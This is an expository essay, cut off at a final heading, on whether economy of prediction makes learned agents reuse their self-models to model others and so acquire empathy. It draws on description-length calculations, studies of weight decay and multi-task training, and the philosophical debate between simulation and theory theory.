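# Whether economy of prediction leads learned agents to model others with the machinery they use for themselves

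## The argument and the terms it uses

An agent that learns to predict its surroundings will have to predict the other agents in them. It could build a model of those agents from scratch, or it could reuse the parts that keep track of itself. A line of argument in artificial intelligence and neuroscience holds that reuse takes fewer resources and that learning systems therefore tend towards it. On this view, reuse may also carry over the agent's evaluations. If the agent represents its own injuries as bad and uses the same representation for the injuries of others, it may represent those as bad too.

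A simulated agent might live in a flat field with scattered food. Its energy falls slowly and rises when it eats. Occasionally it has an accident that sharply reduces its energy and leaves it unable to move. After many such episodes, the agent has learned that when it is damaged it will stay where it is and lose more energy, and that it should avoid this state. Then a second agent has the same accident, and the first has to predict what will happen next, if only to know whether its rival will reach the food. Yoshida and Man (2025) built a very similar environment in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. The argument applies to it as follows.

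1. *Others are worth predicting.* What the second agent does changes what the first will see and what it will get to eat, so errors about the second agent are costly.
2. *The agent already has self-machinery*, meaning the parts that represent, predict or produce its own states and choices. (The self-model is narrower. It represents and predicts the agent's states and actions but does not produce them.)
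3. *Reuse is cheaper than duplication.* Reuse means using the same parameters or internal features for another agent as for oneself. A separate set takes up room and needs its own examples to learn from.
4. *Training finds the cheaper solution.*
5. *The value function reads the shared code.* Whatever estimates how good a situation is for the agent takes its input from features that now also describe the other.
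6. *So the states of others acquire valence.* The neighbour's accident comes out as bad, and the agent acts accordingly.

The first four steps are about prediction, and they are compatible with an agent that foresees its neighbour's starvation perfectly and does nothing about it. Motivation enters only with the claim about the value function, and the conclusion in step 6 depends on that claim. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, illustrates the gap with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that can look up the worth of any state it imagines. AIXI would model other minds extremely well and have no empathy at all. Real agents must instead estimate worth from the rewards they have received, and those estimates can assign value to things they were never meant to cover.

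### Codes, tags and values

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them slightly with each example until the outputs are right often enough. The trained network converts each situation it is given into a long list of intermediate numbers, which is its internal code for that situation. Just as two numbers can specify a point on a map, several thousand can specify a point in a space with too many dimensions to draw. This space of internal codes is called the latent space. Distance in it matters because later parts of the network tend to treat nearby points alike. A feature is a recognisable ingredient of the code, such as "damaged" or "near food", and is often a direction in the space.

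The codes for "I am damaged" and "the other one is damaged" could share most of their components, but they should not share all of them. If an agent's code didn't specify who was damaged, the agent would stop moving whenever it saw an immobilised neighbour. The component that specifies whose state is being represented is called the ownership tag.

Values take a little more explaining. In reinforcement learning an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Yoshida and Man define the reward as

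r(t+1) = β · (D(t) − D(t+1)),

where the drive D measures how far the agent's energy has strayed from its healthy level and β is a positive constant. Whatever brings the energy back towards that level pays, and whatever pushes it away costs. But a reward concerns only what has just happened, and to choose well the agent needs a forecast. The value function is that forecast, a learned estimate of how good a situation is for the agent. In the usual formalism it estimates the sum of all rewards from there on, with later ones counting for less:

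V(z) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ at least 0 and below 1,

where z is the internal code of the situation. The agent will never have visited most of the situations it has to judge, so V must extend from codes that reward has followed to codes that merely lie near them.

Valence is the good-or-bad evaluation of a represented situation that steers what the agent does. The word implies nothing about feeling. Steering is essential to the definition because a network can predict a reward without that prediction steering anything. A commenter made this objection to Millidge's essay, which uses the term "learnt reward model", arguing that a predictor of immediate reward is just more knowledge about the world, like a guess at whether the next number will be even. Such a prediction need not affect any decision, so the commenter preferred the name "value function". Byrnes (2024),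 in *Against empathy-by-default*, treats Millidge's term as roughly equivalent to his own "valence guess".

The last two steps of the argument amount to spillover, in which the agent assigns value learned from its own states to similar states of others. Suppose the agent has learned from experience that V(damaged, mine) is low but has not yet learned anything about V(damaged, theirs). Spillover has occurred if V(damaged, theirs) is also low just because the two codes are close.

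Part of the argument rests on predictive economy, the pressure on a predictor to reach a given accuracy with less stored structure and less data. Description length measures this economy. It is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given that model. Using one "damaged" feature for both itself and others shortens an agent's model. But if others break down in ways the agent never does, the shared feature predicts them badly, and the bits saved on the model are needed to correct its predictions of the data.

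### Shared content, shared process, shared value readout

"The same parts" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about the argument comes from sliding between them.

Shared content is the most modest kind of sharing. The agent has one "damaged" feature, or one "pain" feature, which is active whenever anyone, itself included, is damaged or in pain. For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with a given emotion, averaged the internal activity the stories produced, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave a direction in latent space for each of 171 emotion words. The direction for "desperate", drawn from fictional characters, is also active when a user mentions a long spell of unemployment and an eviction notice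 without naming any emotion. These directions do not by themselves track any particular person's state over a conversation, including the assistant's. The model can still determine who is desperate from where earlier in the text the direction was active.

Such a feature is not enough to establish valence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or a user, so the concept alone is not yet an emotion of the agent. Sofroniew and colleagues did find that artificially strengthening some of these directions changes which activities the model prefers, but they strengthened them on descriptions of activities that the assistant was choosing for itself. Their result therefore does not show whether a stranger's distress affects the model's choices through the same direction.

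Shared process means simulation, in which an agent predicts another by running its own decision process on the other's situation. The first agent in the field would feed the second one's position and energy into the machinery that picks its own actions, and use the output as its prediction. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) traces the idea to the philosopher Robert Gordon, who proposed in 1986 that people explain and predict others by putting themselves in the other's place, without a separate theory of how minds work. Two models can have the same design without sharing a process. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), the agent's model of its opponent has the same structure as its model of itself, but the two are separate copies, and dedicated modules predict the opponent's moves. Repeating the structure saves the designers some work but saves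 the agent no storage, so it is not the kind of reuse the economy argument needs.

A shared value readout is the strongest of the three. The agent uses its own value function to rate the other's state as good or bad, and the rating affects what the agent does.

Content and process can both be present without concern for the other person. In Byrnes's example for process, someone is very good at putting herself in another person's shoes and uses the skill to capture, imprison and torture him. Byrnes calls putting oneself in another's shoes "empathetic simulation" and holds that it can come with any motivation or none.

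On content, Yoshida and Man ran an experiment with two agents on a row of five positions. The Partner is trapped at the left end with no access to food. The Possessor can fetch food from the right end and either eat it or carry it to the Partner. An episode ends when either agent's energy leaves the viable range. Each agent also has an outward "expression", five numbers computed from its energy by a fixed function that both agents share. The Possessor learns to decode expressions by practising on its own, where it has access to the right answer, and then applies the decoder to the Partner, which makes this a clear case of an agent using its self-machinery on another.

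When the Possessor received the decoded state only as information, it did not help, and episodes lasted 342 ± 36 steps on average. When the experimenters also added the Partner's estimated drive to the Possessor's own at half weight, so that the Partner's hunger counted against the Possessor, the average rose to 2,812 ± 368. With that coupling, even an untrained decoder with random settings kept the pair going for 1,182 ± 791 steps. This result is noisy, and Yoshida and Man do not claim to understand it fully and did not see it in their simpler food-sharing task, but the average is well above the 342 steps reached with accurate decoding and no coupling.

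The experiment shows little more than that one kind of reuse can occur without another. The Possessor's network received the Partner's state through a separate input, so it did not have to learn whose state it was. The two agents' hunger never had to share a code that the value function might confuse, so spillover was unlikely to appear.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, go further and reuse the evaluating machinery itself. Their agents play games in which somebody has to do unrewarded work, such as cleaning a river so that apples keep growing for everyone. Each agent fits a model of its own reward to its own experience, then applies it to what it observes of the others. The result is an estimate of what it would have earned in their place, which equals what they did earn only if everyone's rewards work alike. Some versions apply the agent's own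 value function to the other's viewpoint too. Yet in the simpler of their two methods these numbers reach behaviour only because the designers write the agent's objective as

u = r + F,

its own reward r plus a social term F computed from the estimates. Delete F and the agent has the same appraisal of its neighbours and no reason to act on it. The content of F matters as well. One version penalises an agent for falling behind the others, which gives it a motive to punish those who take more. So a value function can return a number for somebody else's situation without that number being valence for the agent, and once a route into behaviour exists, the number can feed help or harm.

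### Where the argument comes from

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky (2009) distinguished prediction from motivation. He argued that brains are so complicated that no human could work out another mind from scratch in a lifetime. Instead, people use the one similar object they have, their own brain, by making it behave like the other person's and seeing what it does. He called this empathy. He treated sympathy, hurting when someone else hurts, as an addition that belongs to "the realm of reinforcement". In his account, sympathy was a short evolutionary step from empathy because the mirroring machinery already existed. He did not expect an artificial mind to need either empathy or sympathy.

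Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, likewise finds it plausible that humans model each other with the machinery they use for themselves, as an "algorithmic shortcut", and thinks an AI with a different architecture much less likely to do so. He adds that the machinery for others may have come first, from keeping track of tribal politics, and that evolution may then have turned it inward. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the same order. Language models also fit this order better. As Sofroniew and colleagues describe the training, a model first learns to predict text by and about people, and only later learns to speak as one particular character, the assistant, drawing on what it knows of people. Sharing would then run from others to self, and "the agent already has self-machinery" would be the wrong starting point for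 the numbered argument.

Millidge argues that reuse is economical. Keeping separate versions of every concept for oneself and for others would take "at best twice as much space to store" and twice the data to learn, so a sensible learner combines them. He argues that value then spreads through the shared representations without any special evolved mechanism. Byrnes agrees that the meanings overlap and expects that overlap to last, but he denies that the overlap in motivation lasts.

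Part of the difficulty in following these exchanges is verbal, since "empathy" names the predicting in some works and the caring in others.

| | Knowing or predicting the other's state | Being moved by it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | empathy | sympathy |
| Millidge | mentalizing | empathy |
| Byrnes | empathetic simulation | empathy |
| Yoshida and Man | cognitive empathy | affective empathy |
| Mohamed and colleagues | cognitive empathy | motivational empathy |

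When Millidge writes that AIXI has no empathy, he means that it would not be moved by other people's pain. In Yudkowsky's terms, the same sentence would mean that AIXI predicts people without putting itself in their place.

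## How much a predictor saves by modelling others with its self-model

The claim that reuse is cheaper than duplication is a claim about quantities, and description length gives a way to work them out. In the most direct method, the two-part code, a sender transmits a long record of observations as a message in two parts: a model that predicts them, and whatever the receiver needs to put the model's mistakes right. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the length of the best such message as

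L(total) = min over θ of [ L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(data) ].

Here θ is one setting of the model's parameters, L(θ) is the number of bits needed to state that setting, and Q_θ(data) is the probability the model assigns to the observed data. An observation assigned a probability of one half adds one bit to the message, and one assigned a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten. A more elaborate model shortens the message only if it reduces the bits needed for the data by more than it increases L(θ).

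A description can be shorter if the receiver already has relevant information. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with the text of *Hamlet*. A receiver who has never come across the play needs the whole text, perhaps as a compressed file, while one who has memorised it needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". If S is the agent's self-model and O is a model of another agent, then K(O) is the length of the shortest description of O, and the conditional complexity K(O | S) is the length of the shortest description of O for a receiver who already has S.

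An agent that predicts itself already has S. To predict its neighbour through S it must pay for K(O | S), for the ownership tag, and for the routing that feeds the neighbour's situation into the self-model and brings the answer back out. Reuse pays when

K(O | S) + tag and routing < K(O).

K(O | S) can exceed K(O) by at most a small constant, because the receiver can ignore S. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a closely related bound: up to a constant, the saving from already having one piece of information when describing another is between zero and the complexity of either piece. So for an ideal coder the inequality fails only if S shares almost no information with O, or if the tag and routing take many bits. It is harder to determine how large the saving is and whether a real training process ever achieves it.

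### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that S and O each take 100 million bits to describe, and that the correction that turns S into O takes 20 million. For example, the neighbour might digest more slowly and give up sooner on distant food. An agent that predicts its neighbour with uncorrected S needs an extra 0.01 bits per observation. The table shows how many million bits each policy needs beyond the self-model that the agent already has.

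| Observations of the neighbour | S, uncorrected | S plus correction | Separate O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 billion | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 billion | 200 | 20 | 100 |

Uncorrected reuse takes the fewest bits up to 2 billion observations, because 20 million divided by 0.01 is 2 billion. After that, corrected reuse takes the fewest. The separate model takes as many bits as uncorrected reuse at 10 billion observations, but it takes 80 million more than corrected reuse at any amount of data. The table leaves out the tag and routing, which would have to take more than 80 million bits to change the result. At ten observations a second, a single agent would need a little over six years to make 2 billion observations, while a thousand simulated copies would together need less than two and a half days.

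More data therefore eliminates crude reuse of the self-model, but not reuse with corrections. One commenter on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* wrote that an agent will reuse its own world model for others "with small corrections on top" unless it has huge amounts of data and compute. The exception for data looks unnecessary, because an agent with that much data can learn the corrections, and a second model would then add nothing.

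An agent can also learn a correction in pieces. A piece that takes c bits to state and saves g bits per observation yields a net saving after c/g observations. If 5 million of the 20 million bits removed four fifths of the error, the agent should acquire that piece after 625 million observations and the remaining 15 million bits only after 7.5 billion. An agent with a limited lifetime would go on treating its neighbour as a copy of itself wherever the two rarely differ or the difference takes many bits to state.

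*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of calculation on trained networks. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was harder to learn but better. In other runs the images carried watermarks, which were highly predictive but had to be memorised pattern by pattern. The researchers estimated the description length of a model based on each clue and predicted how much training data a network would need before switching from one clue to another. They then trained networks to see when the switches happened. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

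That is good evidence for the trade-off between model cost and data cost. It is weaker evidence that corrected reuse survives, because colour and shape are separate clues and a network can drop one for the other, whereas a corrected self-model contains the uncorrected one.

### Twice the storage, twice the data

Millidge estimates that keeping self and other entirely separate would "at best" double the storage and data a predictor needs. Sharing one model saves storage and data for different reasons, and neither saving has to be a factor of two.

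An agent that models itself and others separately needs to store a second copy of only the concepts that apply to agents. It needs just one concept of rain, even if it distinguishes its own pain from other people's. If a fraction f of the world model concerns the states and actions of agents, full separation multiplies the storage by 1 + f, which is 1.2 if f is one fifth. With one self-model and one pooled model of everybody else, storage can therefore at most double, although "at best" makes doubling sound like the minimum. Only an agent that kept a complete model of every individual could exceed that limit. Differences between agents reduce the saving further. In the worked example, the two separate models take 200 million bits and the corrected pair takes 120 million, a ratio of about 1.7.

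The storage argument has a more serious gap, which is that a network can keep orthogonal codes for self and other without duplicating parameters. Millidge describes the separated world model as one in which the codes for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are "completely different and orthogonal", that is, at right angles in latent space, so that a reading taken along one picks up nothing of the other. A network could produce such codes by using a single set of parameters to work out that somebody is damaged, then writing the result in one of two places depending on who it is, which takes one extra routing rule. Economy is therefore a strong reason to share the computation but a much weaker reason for the resulting codes to lie close together, as the argument about valence requires.

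If a network represents "damaged" separately for self and other, every later part that uses it has to learn to read both representations. If there are many such parts, a single representation with a tag marking self or other may well be more efficient. Whether it is depends on how much of the later processing is common to self and other.

The saving in data could be far larger than a factor of two. An agent in the field of scattered food reads its own energy level at every step but has to guess its neighbour's from outward signs. Yoshida and Man's Possessor used this imbalance when it learned to decode expressions by practising on its own expressions. Suppose a model needs n examples in which the inner state is known, and a fraction q of all such examples come from other agents. A pooled model is ready after n examples, while a separate model of others has to wait for n/q. If q is one half,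 this gives Millidge's doubling, but if q is one in a thousand, the separate model takes a thousand times as long as the pooled one.

Pooling works this well only to the extent that others resemble the agent, because the agent can't learn from its own case how to correct for the differences. The imbalance can also be reversed, as in language models, which learn about people before they learn about themselves.

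One way of measuring description length puts storage and data into the same currency. In prequential coding the sender never states the parameters. Sender and receiver both train the same kind of network on the observations sent so far, and use its current predictions to encode the next one. Marty and colleagues take the description length of the final model to be the total excess loss that the network runs up on the way there:

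L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [ log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the model after i − 1 examples and p_N is the final one. A simple model, on this measure, is one that the network learns quickly. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps for this reason: the network has already absorbed structure that makes later, more complex solutions cheaper to reach.

The same measure would let researchers estimate K(O | S) by experiment. They could train a network to predict itself, add up its excess loss while it learns to predict another agent, and compare the total with that of an untrained network learning to predict the same agent. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) defines a distance between learning tasks along these lines, as the difficulty of learning a new task given a solution to an old one. The distance is asymmetric, because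 learning a simple task after a complex one is easier than the reverse. An agent with an elaborate self-model might therefore need little extra learning to model a simple neighbour, while a model of that neighbour would be little help to an agent that still had to learn to model itself.

### The self as one agent among many

So far we have assumed that the predictor has only one other agent to predict. When there are many, sharing a model across them still helps, but the self-model may no longer be the best one to share.

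With the same illustrative numbers, an agent that corrects its self-model separately for each of k other agents needs 100 + 20k million bits in total. If half of each correction removes the agent's own peculiarities and half adds the other's, a general model of agents, without any agent's peculiarities, needs only the half that adds. Suppose this general model takes 120 million bits, somewhat more than S because it has to allow for many kinds of agent, and each agent, including the self, has an entry of 10 million bits. The total is then 120 + 10(k + 1) million. The two schemes need the same number of bits with three other agents. With a hundred, the general model takes 1,130 million bits, corrected copies of the self-model take 2,100 million, and separate models take 10,100 million.

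In a world with many agents, then, the shortest code may well be one general model of agents, which an agent turns into a self-model by adding its own details. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a theoretical agent that is somewhat similar. It has beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent itself, and it updates them on its own actions as well as on what it perceives. It uses the same weighted mixture of possible universes to predict its own next action (its self-model) and what it will perceive after that action (its environment model), so neither model has to exist before the other.

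Description length can't establish that the self-model came first. Up to small terms, K(S) + K(O | S) equals K(O) + K(S | O), so describing the self-model and then the correction for the other takes the same total length as describing them in the reverse order. Economy is therefore equally compatible with Soares's suggestion that the machinery for modelling others came first.

This weakens the versions of the argument that rely on simulation, such as Yudkowsky's, because a general model learned from watching a hundred agents can predict the next one without involving the machinery that chooses the predictor's own actions. It weakens Millidge's version less, because that version requires only a "damaged" feature that is indifferent to who is damaged, and a general model of agents would have one. Millidge expects any world model with enough capacity and data to learn to model other minds, because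 doing so improves its predictions so much.

However, a general model makes the distinction between self and other easier to read. Each agent has its own entry, and accurate prediction depends on knowing which entry applies. A value function that takes its input from such a model also has access to the label showing whose entry it is, so it should be less likely to confuse one agent's injury with another's.

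The commenter who expected "small corrections" saw a way for the confusion to return. An agent that can already predict how other agents choose and what they value has, in effect, a general version of its own machinery for choosing and valuing. The original, specialised machinery might then shrink to an instruction to act, and value the results, as the agent's model of itself would, plus corrections. The agent's values would then share parts with its model of other people's values. The commenter expected some leakage between them if the corrections were small, but also expected further optimisation to work against it.

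### What ordinary training charges for

The calculations so far have counted every bit of the agent's model towards the total code length. Ordinary training minimises the prediction error, which corresponds to the data term of the two-part code, but has no explicit penalty for the parameters. The builders of a network fix its size in advance, and a network with a billion parameters takes up the same memory whether it has one "damaged" feature or two.

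Ordinary networks are very inefficient as two-part codes if every parameter is written out in full. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) calculates that a million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times what it takes to list the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with no model at all. Researchers can add a penalty for description length to the training objective, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs such objectives for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Without such an objective, any preference for sharing machinery between modelling oneself and modelling others has to arise indirectly.

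Limited capacity is the most obvious reason for a predictor to reuse its self-model for others. A small network may not have enough neurons to learn the same thing twice and still do its other tasks, though this should matter less as networks grow.

Weight decay is another. It shrinks every weight a little after each update, which amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so the network can balance the two to minimise the penalty. Each neuron's penalty is then proportional to the length of its vector of outgoing weights, measured with the incoming weights scaled to a standard length. Suppose one neuron that detects damage feeds two predictions, "I will stay put" and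 "the neighbour will stay put", each with a weight of 1. Its penalty is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, whereas two neurons feeding one prediction each would have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) shows that weight decay encourages networks with several outputs to share neurons. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) finds that training on several tasks at once can change what shallow networks learn even if the tasks have nothing in common. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) shows that weight decay still ties the tasks to a common representation in extremely wide networks, so the effect doesn't require a shortage of neurons. These results are harder to apply to an agent with a neighbour because the inputs differ. The 2024 analysis gives every task the same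 data points, whereas the agent senses its own damage from inside and its neighbour's by sight. Something must translate the two into a common code before one neuron can serve both.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied a case much closer to this. Their network has several kinds of input and output, each with its own layer of weights, and a hidden layer that every route from input to output can use. Every route sends training signals through the shared weights, so they learn faster than weights that serve a single route. When shared and dedicated pathways can both reduce the same error, the pathway with the most sharing does so fastest and comes to dominate. Its hidden code doesn't record which kind of input it came from. The gates that open and close the routes hold that information, as they would hold an ownership tag stored entirely in the routing.

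Gradient descent could favour reuse in this way even without a penalty on size, but only under strict conditions. The researchers specified the gates themselves, so the network never had to learn whose state was whose. Every route had to compute the same function, as if all agents worked exactly alike. In their tests, networks reliably learned to share only when training covered about 40% of the combinations of input and output and the weights started out small. Networks that started with large weights fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the rest. The bias towards sharing also gets stronger as more routes are trained, which would favour a general model of agents over a self-model reused for one neighbour.

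Some theorists look for the preference in the geometry of the parameter space. If a fraction v of all parameter settings solves the task in roughly the same way, it takes about −log₂ v bits to pick out that solution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) builds a two-part code for networks on this idea. In a network with only one "damaged" feature, the parameters that a second would have used are free to vary, so more settings should implement the network and fewer bits should specify it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the parameter space. They leave open whether this extends to short programs in general and what it means for practical training methods.

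Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves the tightest link so far between weight decay and description length. For looped networks, which apply the same block of layers over and over, with weights that are multiples of a fixed step δ,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the left side is the smallest total size of weights that can compute the function f. The relation is exact only in the limit of very complex functions. Applied roughly to the worked example, it gives about 7.3 million weights of the smallest size for two separate models and about 4.5 million for a self-model with a correction, so a well-chosen amount of weight decay ought to prefer reuse. But the theorem is about the best network there is. It does not cover the path that training takes or whether training arrives, and Musat's preliminary results suggest that drawing the weights at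 random does not produce the same preference.

Philosophers of science have been more sceptical of the idea of an inbuilt Occam's razor. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) criticises a 2025 analysis by Mingard and colleagues, which attributes the success of deep networks partly to a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions. Every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so every predictor favours simplicity in some sense, and *Solomonoff induction* argues that there is little use in treating the networks' bias as a stand-in for a universal one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that classical learning theory proved a link between the simplicity of a class of models and success on new data, while the recent accounts concern the simplicity of single models and have no such proof. It also reports an argument, based on work by Teney and colleagues,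 that the bias comes from ReLU neurons and suits images much better than tables of data.

The missing proof is a smaller problem for the economy argument than for the theory of learning, because the economy argument requires only that training favour shared solutions, not that those solutions be right. The complaint about measures of simplicity is a bigger problem, because a model of others that borrows from the self-model has to be short by the standard that the network's training applies. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language of description, and propose to measure it relative to everything the learner can already access. Their example is an AI program whose accessible information includes its own code. By that standard, a description of another agent as a modified version of the learner is short.

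A layer in an ordinary network can use only what earlier layers pass to it, whereas a program can call a subroutine from anywhere. If the "damaged" feature for the self appears late in the network and a prediction about the neighbour needs it earlier, the network must either send the neighbour's situation through the same layers or learn the feature a second time.

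## When a separate model of other minds works better

Philosophers debated the economy of reuse decades before anyone applied it to trained networks. They wanted to explain how ordinary people predict one another. In the 1980s most cognitive scientists assumed that people use a theory of minds, a large and mostly unconscious body of information about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Philosophers call this view the theory theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed simulation as an alternative in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended it in *Interpretation psychologized* (1989).

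Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, described the proposal in detail before arguing against it. On this proposal, a person's beliefs and desires feed a decision-making system, which passes its decisions to the systems that control movement. To predict someone else's decision, the person disconnects the decision-making system from movement, feeds it pretend beliefs and desires that match the other's, and takes the resulting decision as the prediction. Stich and Nichols call this off-line simulation. They compare it to testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, where an engineer can see what happens without calculating it from aerodynamic theory. People can run the decision-making test in their heads because they already have a working human decision-making system.

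According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Goldman thought simulation requires much less information than prediction from a theory. Someone who simulates doesn't need to know that people tend to look for things where they believe them to be, because her own decision-making system already works that way. Goldman also doubted that children could learn a whole psychological theory by the age of four to six, or that they would all arrive at the same one. Stich and Nichols replied that children learn grammar at least as quickly, that children in the same community all learn much the same grammar, and that off-line simulation can't explain how they learn it.

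Gordon concluded that a theory listing the rules of people's thinking would be redundant, because their thinking already follows those rules, even when they simulate others.

### The cost of going off-line

Stich and Nichols replied that Gordon had counted only half the machinery a predictor needs. It needs something that embodies the facts about how people behave and something that applies those facts to the case at hand. Simulation doesn't need a separate store of facts, because it uses the decision-making system, which has to exist anyway. But it does need extra control machinery to disconnect that system from action, supply the pretend inputs and treat the output as a forecast about somebody else. Prediction from a theory requires stored facts but little extra machinery to apply them, since people already reason from stored information about physical objects. Stich and Nichols thought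 that neither side could claim its account was simpler until somebody built working models of both.

Ten years later, Barker, in *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, described a program he had written for this purpose. It converses in English and draws logical inferences. One version predicts people's beliefs by running its own inference rules off-line. When it is told that Brown is intelligent and believes that Smith is a banker and that every banker is rich, it temporarily adopts Brown's beliefs, derives that Smith is not poor, and attributes that conclusion to Brown. If nobody mentions that Brown is intelligent, the program does less inference from his beliefs and doesn't reach that conclusion. Barker needed only a small amount of code to add the ability to predict beliefs this way.

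For the other version, he tried to write down psychological principles that the program could apply by ordinary reasoning. He couldn't make this work, because reliable prediction kept requiring the program to repeat the other person's inferences. He eventually gave the separate module its own copy of the inference engine and its own off-line mechanism, and it needed hundreds of times the computational resources that simulation did.

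This is fairly good evidence that control can require little extra machinery, at least in a program where a human can write the switch by hand, and that a theory may need it too. The factor of hundreds is less persuasive. Barker required both versions to make the same predictions and ensured this by copying, so the separate module was bound to be large. He modelled only beliefs, not desires or actions, and thought researchers should also try neural networks before drawing a conclusion. The copy also adds little description length, because once the original engine exists, "copy this" is a short instruction, however much memory the copy fills. A network that learns by small adjustments has no such instruction, so it would have to learn the second engine from examples.

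Barker gives the example of predicting how three students will answer a mathematics test. One is good at mathematics, one always divides when she should multiply, and one thinks that the word "five" means 9. Anyone who wants to predict their answers has to do the sums, including the wrong ones, so a psychologist who is bad at mathematics will predict them badly. A predictor therefore has a strong reason to reuse its general reasoning for other people, but no comparable reason to reuse its own wants. An agent could use the same reasoning machinery to model everyone's inferences and keep a separate record of what each person wants. Its value function would then have few occasions to respond to another's injury as if it were the agent's own.

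How much control an agent must add to simulate others also depends on what it already does. Stich and Nichols point out that a person could use off-line simulation to work out what she would do if she believed there was a burglar in the basement. An agent that plans by imagining its own future choices must already be able to run its decision process without acting on the result. To simulate someone else, it would only have to replace its own beliefs and desires with the other's. An agent that responds directly to what it senses, without planning, would have to acquire this off-line ability first. Barker considers whether children could similarly build on pretend play, in which they already disengage from reality, but he notes that some theory theorists think pretending itself requires a theory of minds.

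### Telling reuse from a good separate model

Heal worried that the two accounts might not be distinct, because a decision-making system that stands in for another perhaps contains a theory of how such systems work. Stich and Nichols avoid the problem by asking where the information is stored. Simulation is right if a person predicts others with the same system that makes her own decisions, even if that system works by applying a theory, and wrong if the information is in a store that plays no part in those decisions. The same test works for a neural network, where everything the network has learned is in its parameters and sorting them into theories and mechanisms would be hopeless.

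Prediction errors are more useful than accurate predictions for telling whether people use a theory or a simulation, because a good theory and a good simulation give the same answers. A person who predicts others with her own decision-making system should reproduce its quirks, including ones she has never heard of, whereas a theory will miss any quirk it doesn't cover. Stich and Nichols describe an experiment with one-dollar lottery tickets. The experimenters handed some buyers a ticket and let others choose their own. When they tried to buy the tickets back, the first group wanted $1.96 on average and the second $8.67. Stich asked several large classes of students what they would do in each position, and almost none predicted this difference.

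Simulation theorists answer that the decision-making system might be working correctly on bad pretend inputs. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* gives this answer for a related effect, in which people ask more for a coffee mug once they own it but underestimate beforehand how much they will ask. Research by George Loewenstein and others has found many cases in which people's present situation distorts their attempts to imagine a different one. This explanation is plausible, but it makes simulation much harder to test, because almost any wrong prediction could come from a wrong input.

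Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a child and another person looked into a container and agreed that it held only one kind of sweet, such as chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one sweet into a bag out of sight of one of them, and told that person about the move. Four-year-olds who hadn't seen the move worked out what was in the bag. When the other person hadn't seen it, most four-year-olds said that he or she didn't know what was in the bag, while six-year-olds generally got both answers right. Stich and Nichols argue that the younger children already knew that others learn things by seeing and by being told, so they had the inputs that a simulation would need. They also had the machinery, since they had just used it to work out the answer themselves. They had apparently not yet learned that other people find things out by inference. An agent can therefore have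 suitable machinery for its own use and still predict others without it, at least for a while.

Simulation has better support for recognising emotions in faces, where brain damage can impair both the experience and the recognition of the same emotion. By the early 2000s both camps had moved towards hybrid accounts. Goldman allowed that people sometimes predict others from stored information alone, and sometimes simulate what they would do themselves and then adjust for known differences. The second procedure is the self-model with corrections from the bit-counting example. In 2003 Nichols and Stich accepted that something like simulation is the natural way to do certain tasks, and they no longer thought it useful to ask which side had won. They had argued in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997) that people applied the word "simulation" to too many different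 processes, some of which clearly exist and some of which remain controversial.

The hybrid accounts don't specify how much people rely on simulation and how much on theory. Goldman held that people often simulate but declined to say how often. Yet simulation theorists all regarded prediction as a strong case for their view, as Heal remarked in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994). If even human prediction turns out to mix simulation with theory, the economy argument can't assume that a learning system will reuse all the machinery it could.

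### Building a second mind instead

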